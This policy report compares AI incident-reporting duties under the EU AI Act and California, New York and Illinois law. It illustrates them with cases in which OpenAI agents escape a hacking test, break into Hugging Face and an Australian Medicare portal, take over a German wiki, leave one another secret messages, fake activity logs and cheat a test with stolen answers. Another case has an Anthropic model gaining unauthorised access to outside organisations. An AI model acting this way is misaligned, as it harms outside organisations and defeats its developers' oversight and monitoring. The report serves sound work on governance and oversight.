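# Who should have to report AI incidents: developers, deployers or users?

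## Who can see an AI incident, and how incidents come to light

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, such as a bank's scoring tool turning down people it should have accepted. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Incident reporting means telling someone who can act, usually a public authority, about such events. Several governments have written it into AI law since 2024, but their laws differ on who must report. Under the European Union's main route, the organisation using a system tells the company that supplied it, which then tells the authority. California and New York require the developers of the most powerful models to report. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required the organisation using a system to report directly to the state.

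The right reporter depends on what the report is for, so a scheme built for enforcement may need a different reporter from one built for learning. A warning lets others who run the same system switch it off or repair it, so speed matters more than explanation, and whoever is harmed first can report. An investigation needs logs, design documents and staff who can answer questions. For a whole industry to learn, someone has to collect many reports, including near misses, in a comparable form. Enforcement requires naming the party that broke a duty, which gives that party a reason not to report. Researchers broadly favour incident reporting, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews proposals whose design choices and policy goals differ or even conflict.

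### The supply chain

Most AI products involve several parties. A developer trains a general-purpose model. A product builder, or vendor, builds the model into software for a particular job. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses that product in its work. Users, in this report, are private individuals who use an AI system, for instance by asking a chatbot for advice. Affected outsiders are people who don't use the system but experience its effects. One company can have several of these roles.

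| Party | What it can usually observe | What it can usually explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, test results and, if it hosts the model, the requests and answers | Why the model tends to behave as it does |
| Product builder | The product's design and error logs, and complaints from several customers | How the product turns a model's output into a score or an action |
| Deployer | The results of its own use, and what its staff did with them | Local settings and working practice |
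| User | Their own exchange with the system and what came of it | What they asked for and did next |
| Affected outsider | The harm to themselves | Seldom anything about the system |

A developer that hosts its own model can watch a great deal of traffic. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe the usual layers: filters screen requests and answers as they pass, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs look for patterns that both missed. These layers don't show the developer what a business did with an answer, and if a vendor runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer sees no traffic at all. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They add that when harm is spread thinly over many people, the supplier and deployer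 may both be unable to detect it, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

In a hypothetical case, an employer buys a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects older applicants. The vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model. The employer knows who applied, who got through and perhaps how old they were, but no single rejection looks like a fault, and the pattern appears only when someone compares rejection rates by age. The vendor knows what instructions it gave the model, how the tool scores applicants and what tests it ran before sale. It could discover that the tool marks people down for an early graduation year, but it has little reason to look without the employer's figures.

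The model developer sees neither the hiring outcomes nor the tool's design. At most, its servers log requests to assess CVs, with no record of who got an interview. A 58-year-old applicant who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether the reason was age or stronger candidates. An authority would need both the employer's and the vendor's records to establish whether the tool discriminates and why.

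### Who noticed first: Hugging Face and Medicare

The evidence was distributed differently in a July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally when the models got out of the test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself, with no vendor or outside deployer involved, and Hugging Face was the affected outsider.

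OpenAI dates the compromise to 11–13 July in its technical report of 26 August. The incident became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had detected the intrusion earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not which model powered the agent, or even whether the model was a jailbroken commercial one or an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

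On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day that the two events were probably the same incident, and told the public on 21 July.

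Hugging Face noticed first, and OpenAI identified the source. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its statement of 21 July that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two security teams connected, and said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fits the alert of 19 July, which came six days after the compromise ended; Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts OpenAI's delay at a week. OpenAI's account is the only source for what it knew and when, and outside researchers have not checked the internal dates. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning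 and collaboration*, state that OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope and that they did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

By that account, there were earlier signs. An alert on 27 June led responders to a run of the same hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, and it resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It has since written that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Only a near-miss report during those days could have preceded the harm to Hugging Face, and staff would have had to recognise what they were seeing in order to make one.

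Explaining such an event requires more access than noticing it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says independent investigators would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In this case, OpenAI controlled all of this access.

Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026, according to documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) had given the date as 18 July. OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed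 an address for public tip-offs. Australian agencies had not detected the breach themselves. A rule that relied only on victims to report would therefore have missed the Medicare breach, although it would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What people catch and monitors miss

Both intrusions involved security teams and unusual models. One study measured how everyday failures were detected at one company, Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 for services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses rent OpenAI's models. The records held hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI. People reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors caught the rest. In a comparison set from Microsoft's other cloud services,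 people reported only 13.7%.

Part of the gap reflects the immaturity of the services and their monitors. About 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Microsoft may well have narrowed the gap since early 2024. "People" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, and Chen and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two groups.

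About half of the severe cases that the researchers sorted by hand were slow or failing services, and over a third were failed deployments, so these were mostly not incidents in the sense of harm to anyone. Only 14.5% involved a service that ran normally but returned a bad answer, or a content filter that malfunctioned. These cases most resemble the recruitment tool's fault, and Chen and colleagues note that users often find and report them. A monitor that counts failed requests would not detect a tool that promptly returned a wrong score for every CV.

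In the same records, 6.6% of human reports about Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts, which bears on the common worry that accepting reports from people would bring in too many false ones. But human reports took more work to handle, since engineers passed 14.3% of them on to another team, compared with about 9% of monitor alerts, and took longer to fix the problem. The people reporting were also engineers and business customers, and members of the public might do worse.

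Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring. That is a fair reading for reliability failures at one large provider, but the figure is not an estimate of how many cases of discrimination or injury go unnoticed.

### Public databases and the OECD framework

Some incidents reach the public record even though no one is legally required to report them. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from anyone and relies on human reviewers to decide what to include. It accepts alleged harms and near misses, and encourages volunteers with a leaderboard. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, but covers only events that have become public. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor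 that draws on news outlets it considers reputable. In 2025, the OECD was still planning to open the monitor to submissions.

The OECD also has the most widely used definition. An AI incident, in its terms, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
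- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard", which includes near misses. The definition sets no minimum severity, so unlawful age discrimination by the recruitment tool would count. The legal triggers in the EU and California are narrower.

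Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turned this definition into a reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its product recall portal, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four and added some they thought essential. The resulting 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include the date, the type of harm, the sector, the data, the model and how autonomously the system acted.

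The OECD's framework is meant to "allow anyone to report", provided the report meets certain quality standards. People affiliated with the organisation that developed or deployed the system can also describe what the organisation did to stop the harm or reduce the risk, according to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

The OECD's policy catalogue lists its *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as non-binding, and Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national rules that can be used in both mandatory and voluntary schemes. They also concede that policymakers may need further guidelines to obtain information about causes and remedies from "specific actors with privileged access", who in the recruitment case are the employer and the vendor. A rejected applicant could complete the framework's form in good faith and still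 leave most of the technical questions blank.

Databases that depend on the press and on volunteers miss incidents that neither group knows about. None of them could have recorded the Medicare breach before September, because until then only OpenAI knew of it. An entry on the Hugging Face intrusion written on 16 July could not have named a model. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July are public only because OpenAI chose to publish them, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. The recruitment tool would probably come to light only after a lawsuit, a leak or a journalist's investigation, and perhaps never.

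The number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to how often AI causes harm, because it rises with press attention as well as with incidents. There is also no settled way to count harm from one model that recurs across many separate deployments, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If two hundred employers use the same faulty recruitment tool, a database might record one incident for the tool, two hundred for the employers, or only the case that a newspaper reported.

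## The European Union: the deployer tells the provider, who tells the authority

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) contains two reporting routes. The main one starts with the deployer and covers high-risk AI systems, which are those in the regulated products or sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models and starts with the company that makes the model. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts a system or model on the market under its own name, such as the vendor of recruitment software.

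Both routes are for serious incidents. The definition in Article 3(49) covers broadly the same kinds of harm as the OECD's but has a higher threshold for most of them. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights also counts, but a near miss does not.

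### The deployer's notice

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority can therefore receive both a notice from the deployer and a formal report from the provider about the same incident. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the Article 73 rules on provider reports apply to the deployer, with the necessary changes.

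Article 26(5) also imposes a wider duty that covers some near misses. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours and treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. On that reading, if a vendor did not answer an email its customer, an employer, sent on Friday evening, the employer would have to take over the vendor's duty to report from Saturday evening, and arguably investigate a product whose code it cannot inspect. The draft gives no other example of an unreachable provider, only a placeholder for more.

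Article 73 required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September with a consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance as a draft. The 24-hour limits are therefore the Commission's provisional view and are not yet binding.

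### The provider's report

The provider reports to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Even if the provider is still unsure of the cause, it must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If short of time, the provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

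Each outer limit runs from the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. These words could refer only to a deployer that reports because it couldn't reach the provider. They could also mean that the provider's time starts when the deployer finds out, in which case a deployer that kept quiet for two weeks would leave the provider one day of the 15-day limit. The narrower reading is more plausible, since Article 26(5) already has deployers report when they can't reach the provider, and the broader one would penalise a provider for a delay it didn't know about. The Commission's draft mostly supports the narrower reading too. It mentions only the provider's awareness when it explains the 15-day and 10-day limits, although it writes "provider/deployer" in a passage on infrastructure.

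After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before it tells the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include software updates to the components involved and edits to log files. Once notified, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies.

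The draft guidance narrows what counts as causation by excluding incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use by the people operating the system. Misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen is not excluded. A provider and a deployer could easily disagree about which kind of use had occurred, and each would have a reason to blame the other.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed where some reports go. If the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the provider now reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Some sectors, such as law enforcement and finance, are exceptions. An outside deployer of the same system stays under national supervision, so it would still notify its national authority. The AI Office passes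 the provider's report to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the deployer's country.

### Deployers that become providers, and private users

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, modifies it substantially, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. An employer that set up a general office chatbot to rank job applicants could meet the last condition. It would then be responsible for the full Article 73 report, and its staff's prompts would be part of the product under investigation.

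The Omnibus strengthened the original provider's duty to help the new provider. The original provider must now share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put that in its terms of use, and the employer would then have to report incidents without the documents.

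Private users have no duty to report, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. But Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, including private users and affected outsiders such as rejected job applicants. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to a decision. A complaint must also allege an infringement, but someone who has suffered harm may not know whether anyone broke a rule.

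### What applies now

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but most of the provisions it depends on do not apply yet. In the amended Article 113, the European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the rules on becoming a provider and the deployer's duties. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. The legislators said they postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

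Providers of high-risk systems therefore formally have a duty to report, but the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not yet apply. Latvijas Banka treats the duty to report serious incidents as starting in December 2027 or August 2028. That is probably right in practice, since it is hard to see how an authority could enforce the duty before any system is legally high-risk. A cautious provider might still report, because the legislators did not postpone Article 73.

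Older systems may remain exempt permanently. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so a vendor may keep selling new copies of an unchanged product without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

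### The recruitment tool

Suppose the vendor first sells its recruitment tool in January 2028, and some months later an employer compares rejection rates by age and finds the pattern. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is a listed use. It is less certain whether the pattern is a serious incident. The European Commission would require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. The example does not mention age, but the Charter also prohibits age discrimination, so the same reasoning should apply.

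Scale is the harder condition for the employer to judge. A firm with forty applicants might reasonably doubt that its own figures qualify, while the vendor could see the same pattern at two hundred customers. If the firm concludes that it has a serious incident, the draft would give it 24 hours to tell the vendor, and it would then have to tell the authority. The vendor would have to report as soon as it found a reasonable likelihood that the tool was responsible, and within 15 days at most. If the tool was rejecting older applicants in three or more member states, the two-day limit for a widespread infringement could apply. Before reporting, the vendor could not retrain the scoring if that would obscure the cause.

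This reporting route depends on the employer checking for problems. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, but Article 26(5) requires them to report a serious incident only once they have identified one. The Omnibus allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but does not require them to. Unless the vendor's instructions call for comparing outcomes across groups, the route gives employers little reason to do so, because the comparison may create evidence against them and without it they have nothing to report.

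The vendor may have trouble getting answers from the company whose model it used. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, notes that the Act does not require ordinary general-purpose model providers and downstream businesses to share serious-incident information with each other. The Act does require the vendor and its model supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Whether the vendor learns of a known fault in the model could depend on how well that agreement is drafted.

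If the vendor had first sold the tool in 2026 and not changed its design since, neither the vendor nor a private employer would be required to report under the Act, even in 2030. A rejected applicant would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The second route does not involve deployers. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

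The law's only time limit is "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds specific deadlines, which the law firm network act legal sets out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They mostly match those for high-risk systems:

| Event | High-risk system, Article 73 | Model with systemic risk, Code of Practice |
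|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines apply to the first report, and signatories then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved. In November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports, separate from its draft form for high-risk systems.

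Signatories also commit to making it easier for downstream businesses, users and others to send them or the authorities information about serious incidents. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, so it does not require those other parties to report anything. Deployers have a duty to report only under Article 26(5), which applies to high-risk systems.

Unlike the Act, the Code gives near misses a role. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), signatories use them to identify risks and to decide when to reassess their safety frameworks or update their reports on a model. These uses are internal, and a near miss does not itself have to be reported.

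The first publicly known report since the Commission gained its power to fine concerned an event that may not have qualified. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with one another. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not disclose when OpenAI had sent it. Nobody has publicly stated which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

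Hennis doubts that the episode met the legal definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and filling a disused wiki with machine chatter is far from serious harm to property. One explanation for reporting it anyway is a clause in the Code under which "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The clause makes it less risky for a provider to report a doubtful case, but it doesn't help with cases the provider misses. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered the wiki takeover.

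### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and Article 55 binds the providers of models on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's August 2026 commentary for the think tank cep, concluded from these provisions that the intrusion probably fell outside the reporting duty. OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released.

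In October, two months after Küsters's commentary, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) took the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. They argue that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office, though a company may disclose something without being obliged to.

The text gives some support to the view that the Act applies. The exemption for testing does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a live company is plainly operating in the real world, even if OpenAI meant to keep the test closed. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that interpretation, the Act covers a model that a company already uses in its own work, even if no customer can buy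 it.

The Commission told the news service MLex (2026) that internal use, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests a possible limit on reporting. It states that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An attack on another company is hard to describe as purely internal. If OpenAI's agents had not got beyond its own servers, the case for requiring a report would have been much weaker. The failure of containment would have been almost the same, so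 a duty that depends on how far an escaped agent gets is a poor way to collect reports of near misses.

Even if the Act applies, the intrusion has to count as a serious incident. It caused no death or infrastructure failure, so the most likely category in Article 3(49) is serious harm to property. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. The Code gives a company five days to report such a breach after learning that its model was involved. By OpenAI's account, it learned this on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

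The AI Office has meanwhile asked model providers for information itself. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received them. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

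Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests to the two companies concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Euronews, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The AI Office can use such requests to obtain the logs and explanations that a good incident report would have contained, but only after it has learned of the incident some other way. The requests also do not settle whether either company had a duty to report, which legal experts were still disputing in October.

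## The United States: laws that bind the frontier developer

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies building the most powerful models to assess whether they could cause mass deaths, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after OpenAI and eight of the state's members of Congress opposed it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

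A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it is "much narrower than its predecessor". The law has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model, and all three require only developers to report.

### California's SB 53

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, which means one of these events:

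- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

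"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

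Only the deception category requires no harm, so only that category could include a near miss. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

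Members of the public can report through the same office. The law does not define "member of the public", so a hospital or bank could presumably use the channel too. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The form asks for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons the incident qualifies. An outsider could rarely answer the last question. For example, a hospital might see that an AI agent had ignored its instructions, but it would not be able to tell whether the agent had also deceived its developer.

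Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. It is also allowed to pass reports to other parts of government. These provisions don't require anyone to warn the businesses that use the same model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. The Act defines a critical safety incident in almost the same words as California's law, but gives developers much less time to report one.

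| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Time runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
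| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 |

Under the "reasonable belief" test, a developer cannot gain time by delaying a formal finding. In both states, smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the fines under these provisions apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Two other differences affect how much the states will learn. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California protects employees who report dangers from inside a frontier developer, and that RAISE has no such provision. But New York's office can write rules to request more information, including after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

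New York is preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would add independent audits and might limit developers' computing resources.

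Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same definition of an incident. It mainly adds a requirement for large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might find an incident that a developer had missed or kept to itself, though only after the event.

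### Models that someone else has modified

When Hochul signed the first version of RAISE, she announced in a memo that she and the legislature had agreed on several changes. One would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a frontier model that an "unaffiliated third party" has modified. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes the memo.

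The clause does not appear in the text that Hochul signed in March. Its absence probably makes little practical difference, because the law requires only a short, plain statement and lets the developer amend it later. A developer can write that it does not know what a customer did to the model.

The governor's wording still reflects a weakness of developer-only reporting, which is that the developer may not know the facts it has to report. Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight frontier model, retrains it to control industrial equipment and removes some of its safeguards. The company has not itself used 10^26 operations, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duty to report. If the model then injures someone, the original developer may have to file a report on changes it has never seen. The clause would have spared the developer from claiming to know about those changes,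 but the state would still have lacked that information.

### The case for binding developers alone

A regulator can supervise a few companies more closely than it can supervise every business that uses AI. New York's office will publish a list of registered large developers and charge them for its running costs. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

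Developers also hold technical knowledge that governments lack. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early statement of this argument from 2024, reasoned that governments need current information from inside the industry because the capabilities of frontier systems are often unpredictable and so their risks keep changing. It proposed legal protection for developers that took part, since they might fear that a report would be used against them in court. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they reported in good faith. RAISE keeps incident reports out of public records but gives no protection from liability.

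The developer is usually also the party that can repair the model. A developer that hosts its model can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, while a deployer can only stop using it. This argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The most dangerous systems may have no outside deployer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Nobody else can report what happens inside the company unless it affects someone outside it. This is the best reason to put a reporting duty on developers, but it does not show that deployers should be exempt.

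The industry has commented mainly on what reporting rules should cover. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a body set up by leading AI developers, argued in a May brief that policymakers often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response, which serve different purposes. It warned that a scheme that confuses them could be "too broad to be actionable or too narrow to enable meaningful oversight". A law limited to catastrophic harm avoids a flood of minor reports, but the Hugging Face intrusion, two months after the brief, raised the question of whether California's law was too narrow.

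### Hugging Face and the Californian threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not intended to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They agreed that the intrusion fell outside the categories that require harm, since it caused no injury and only limited financial loss, which left deception as the only category that might apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but it was not yet public whether they had also tried to hide this. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on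 a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Later evidence strengthened the case on deception. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's late-August findings, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The condition on risk is still open to argument. The behaviours in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk include an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but the attack would also have to indicate a materially greater chance of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though a court could reach a different one.

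If the intrusion had qualified, the 15-day period would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI says it made the connection, to 4 August. New York's rule would have required a report by 23 July if it had been in force. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the takeover of the German wiki or the cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

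### Which models the laws count

The threshold of 10^26 operations may leave out some leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

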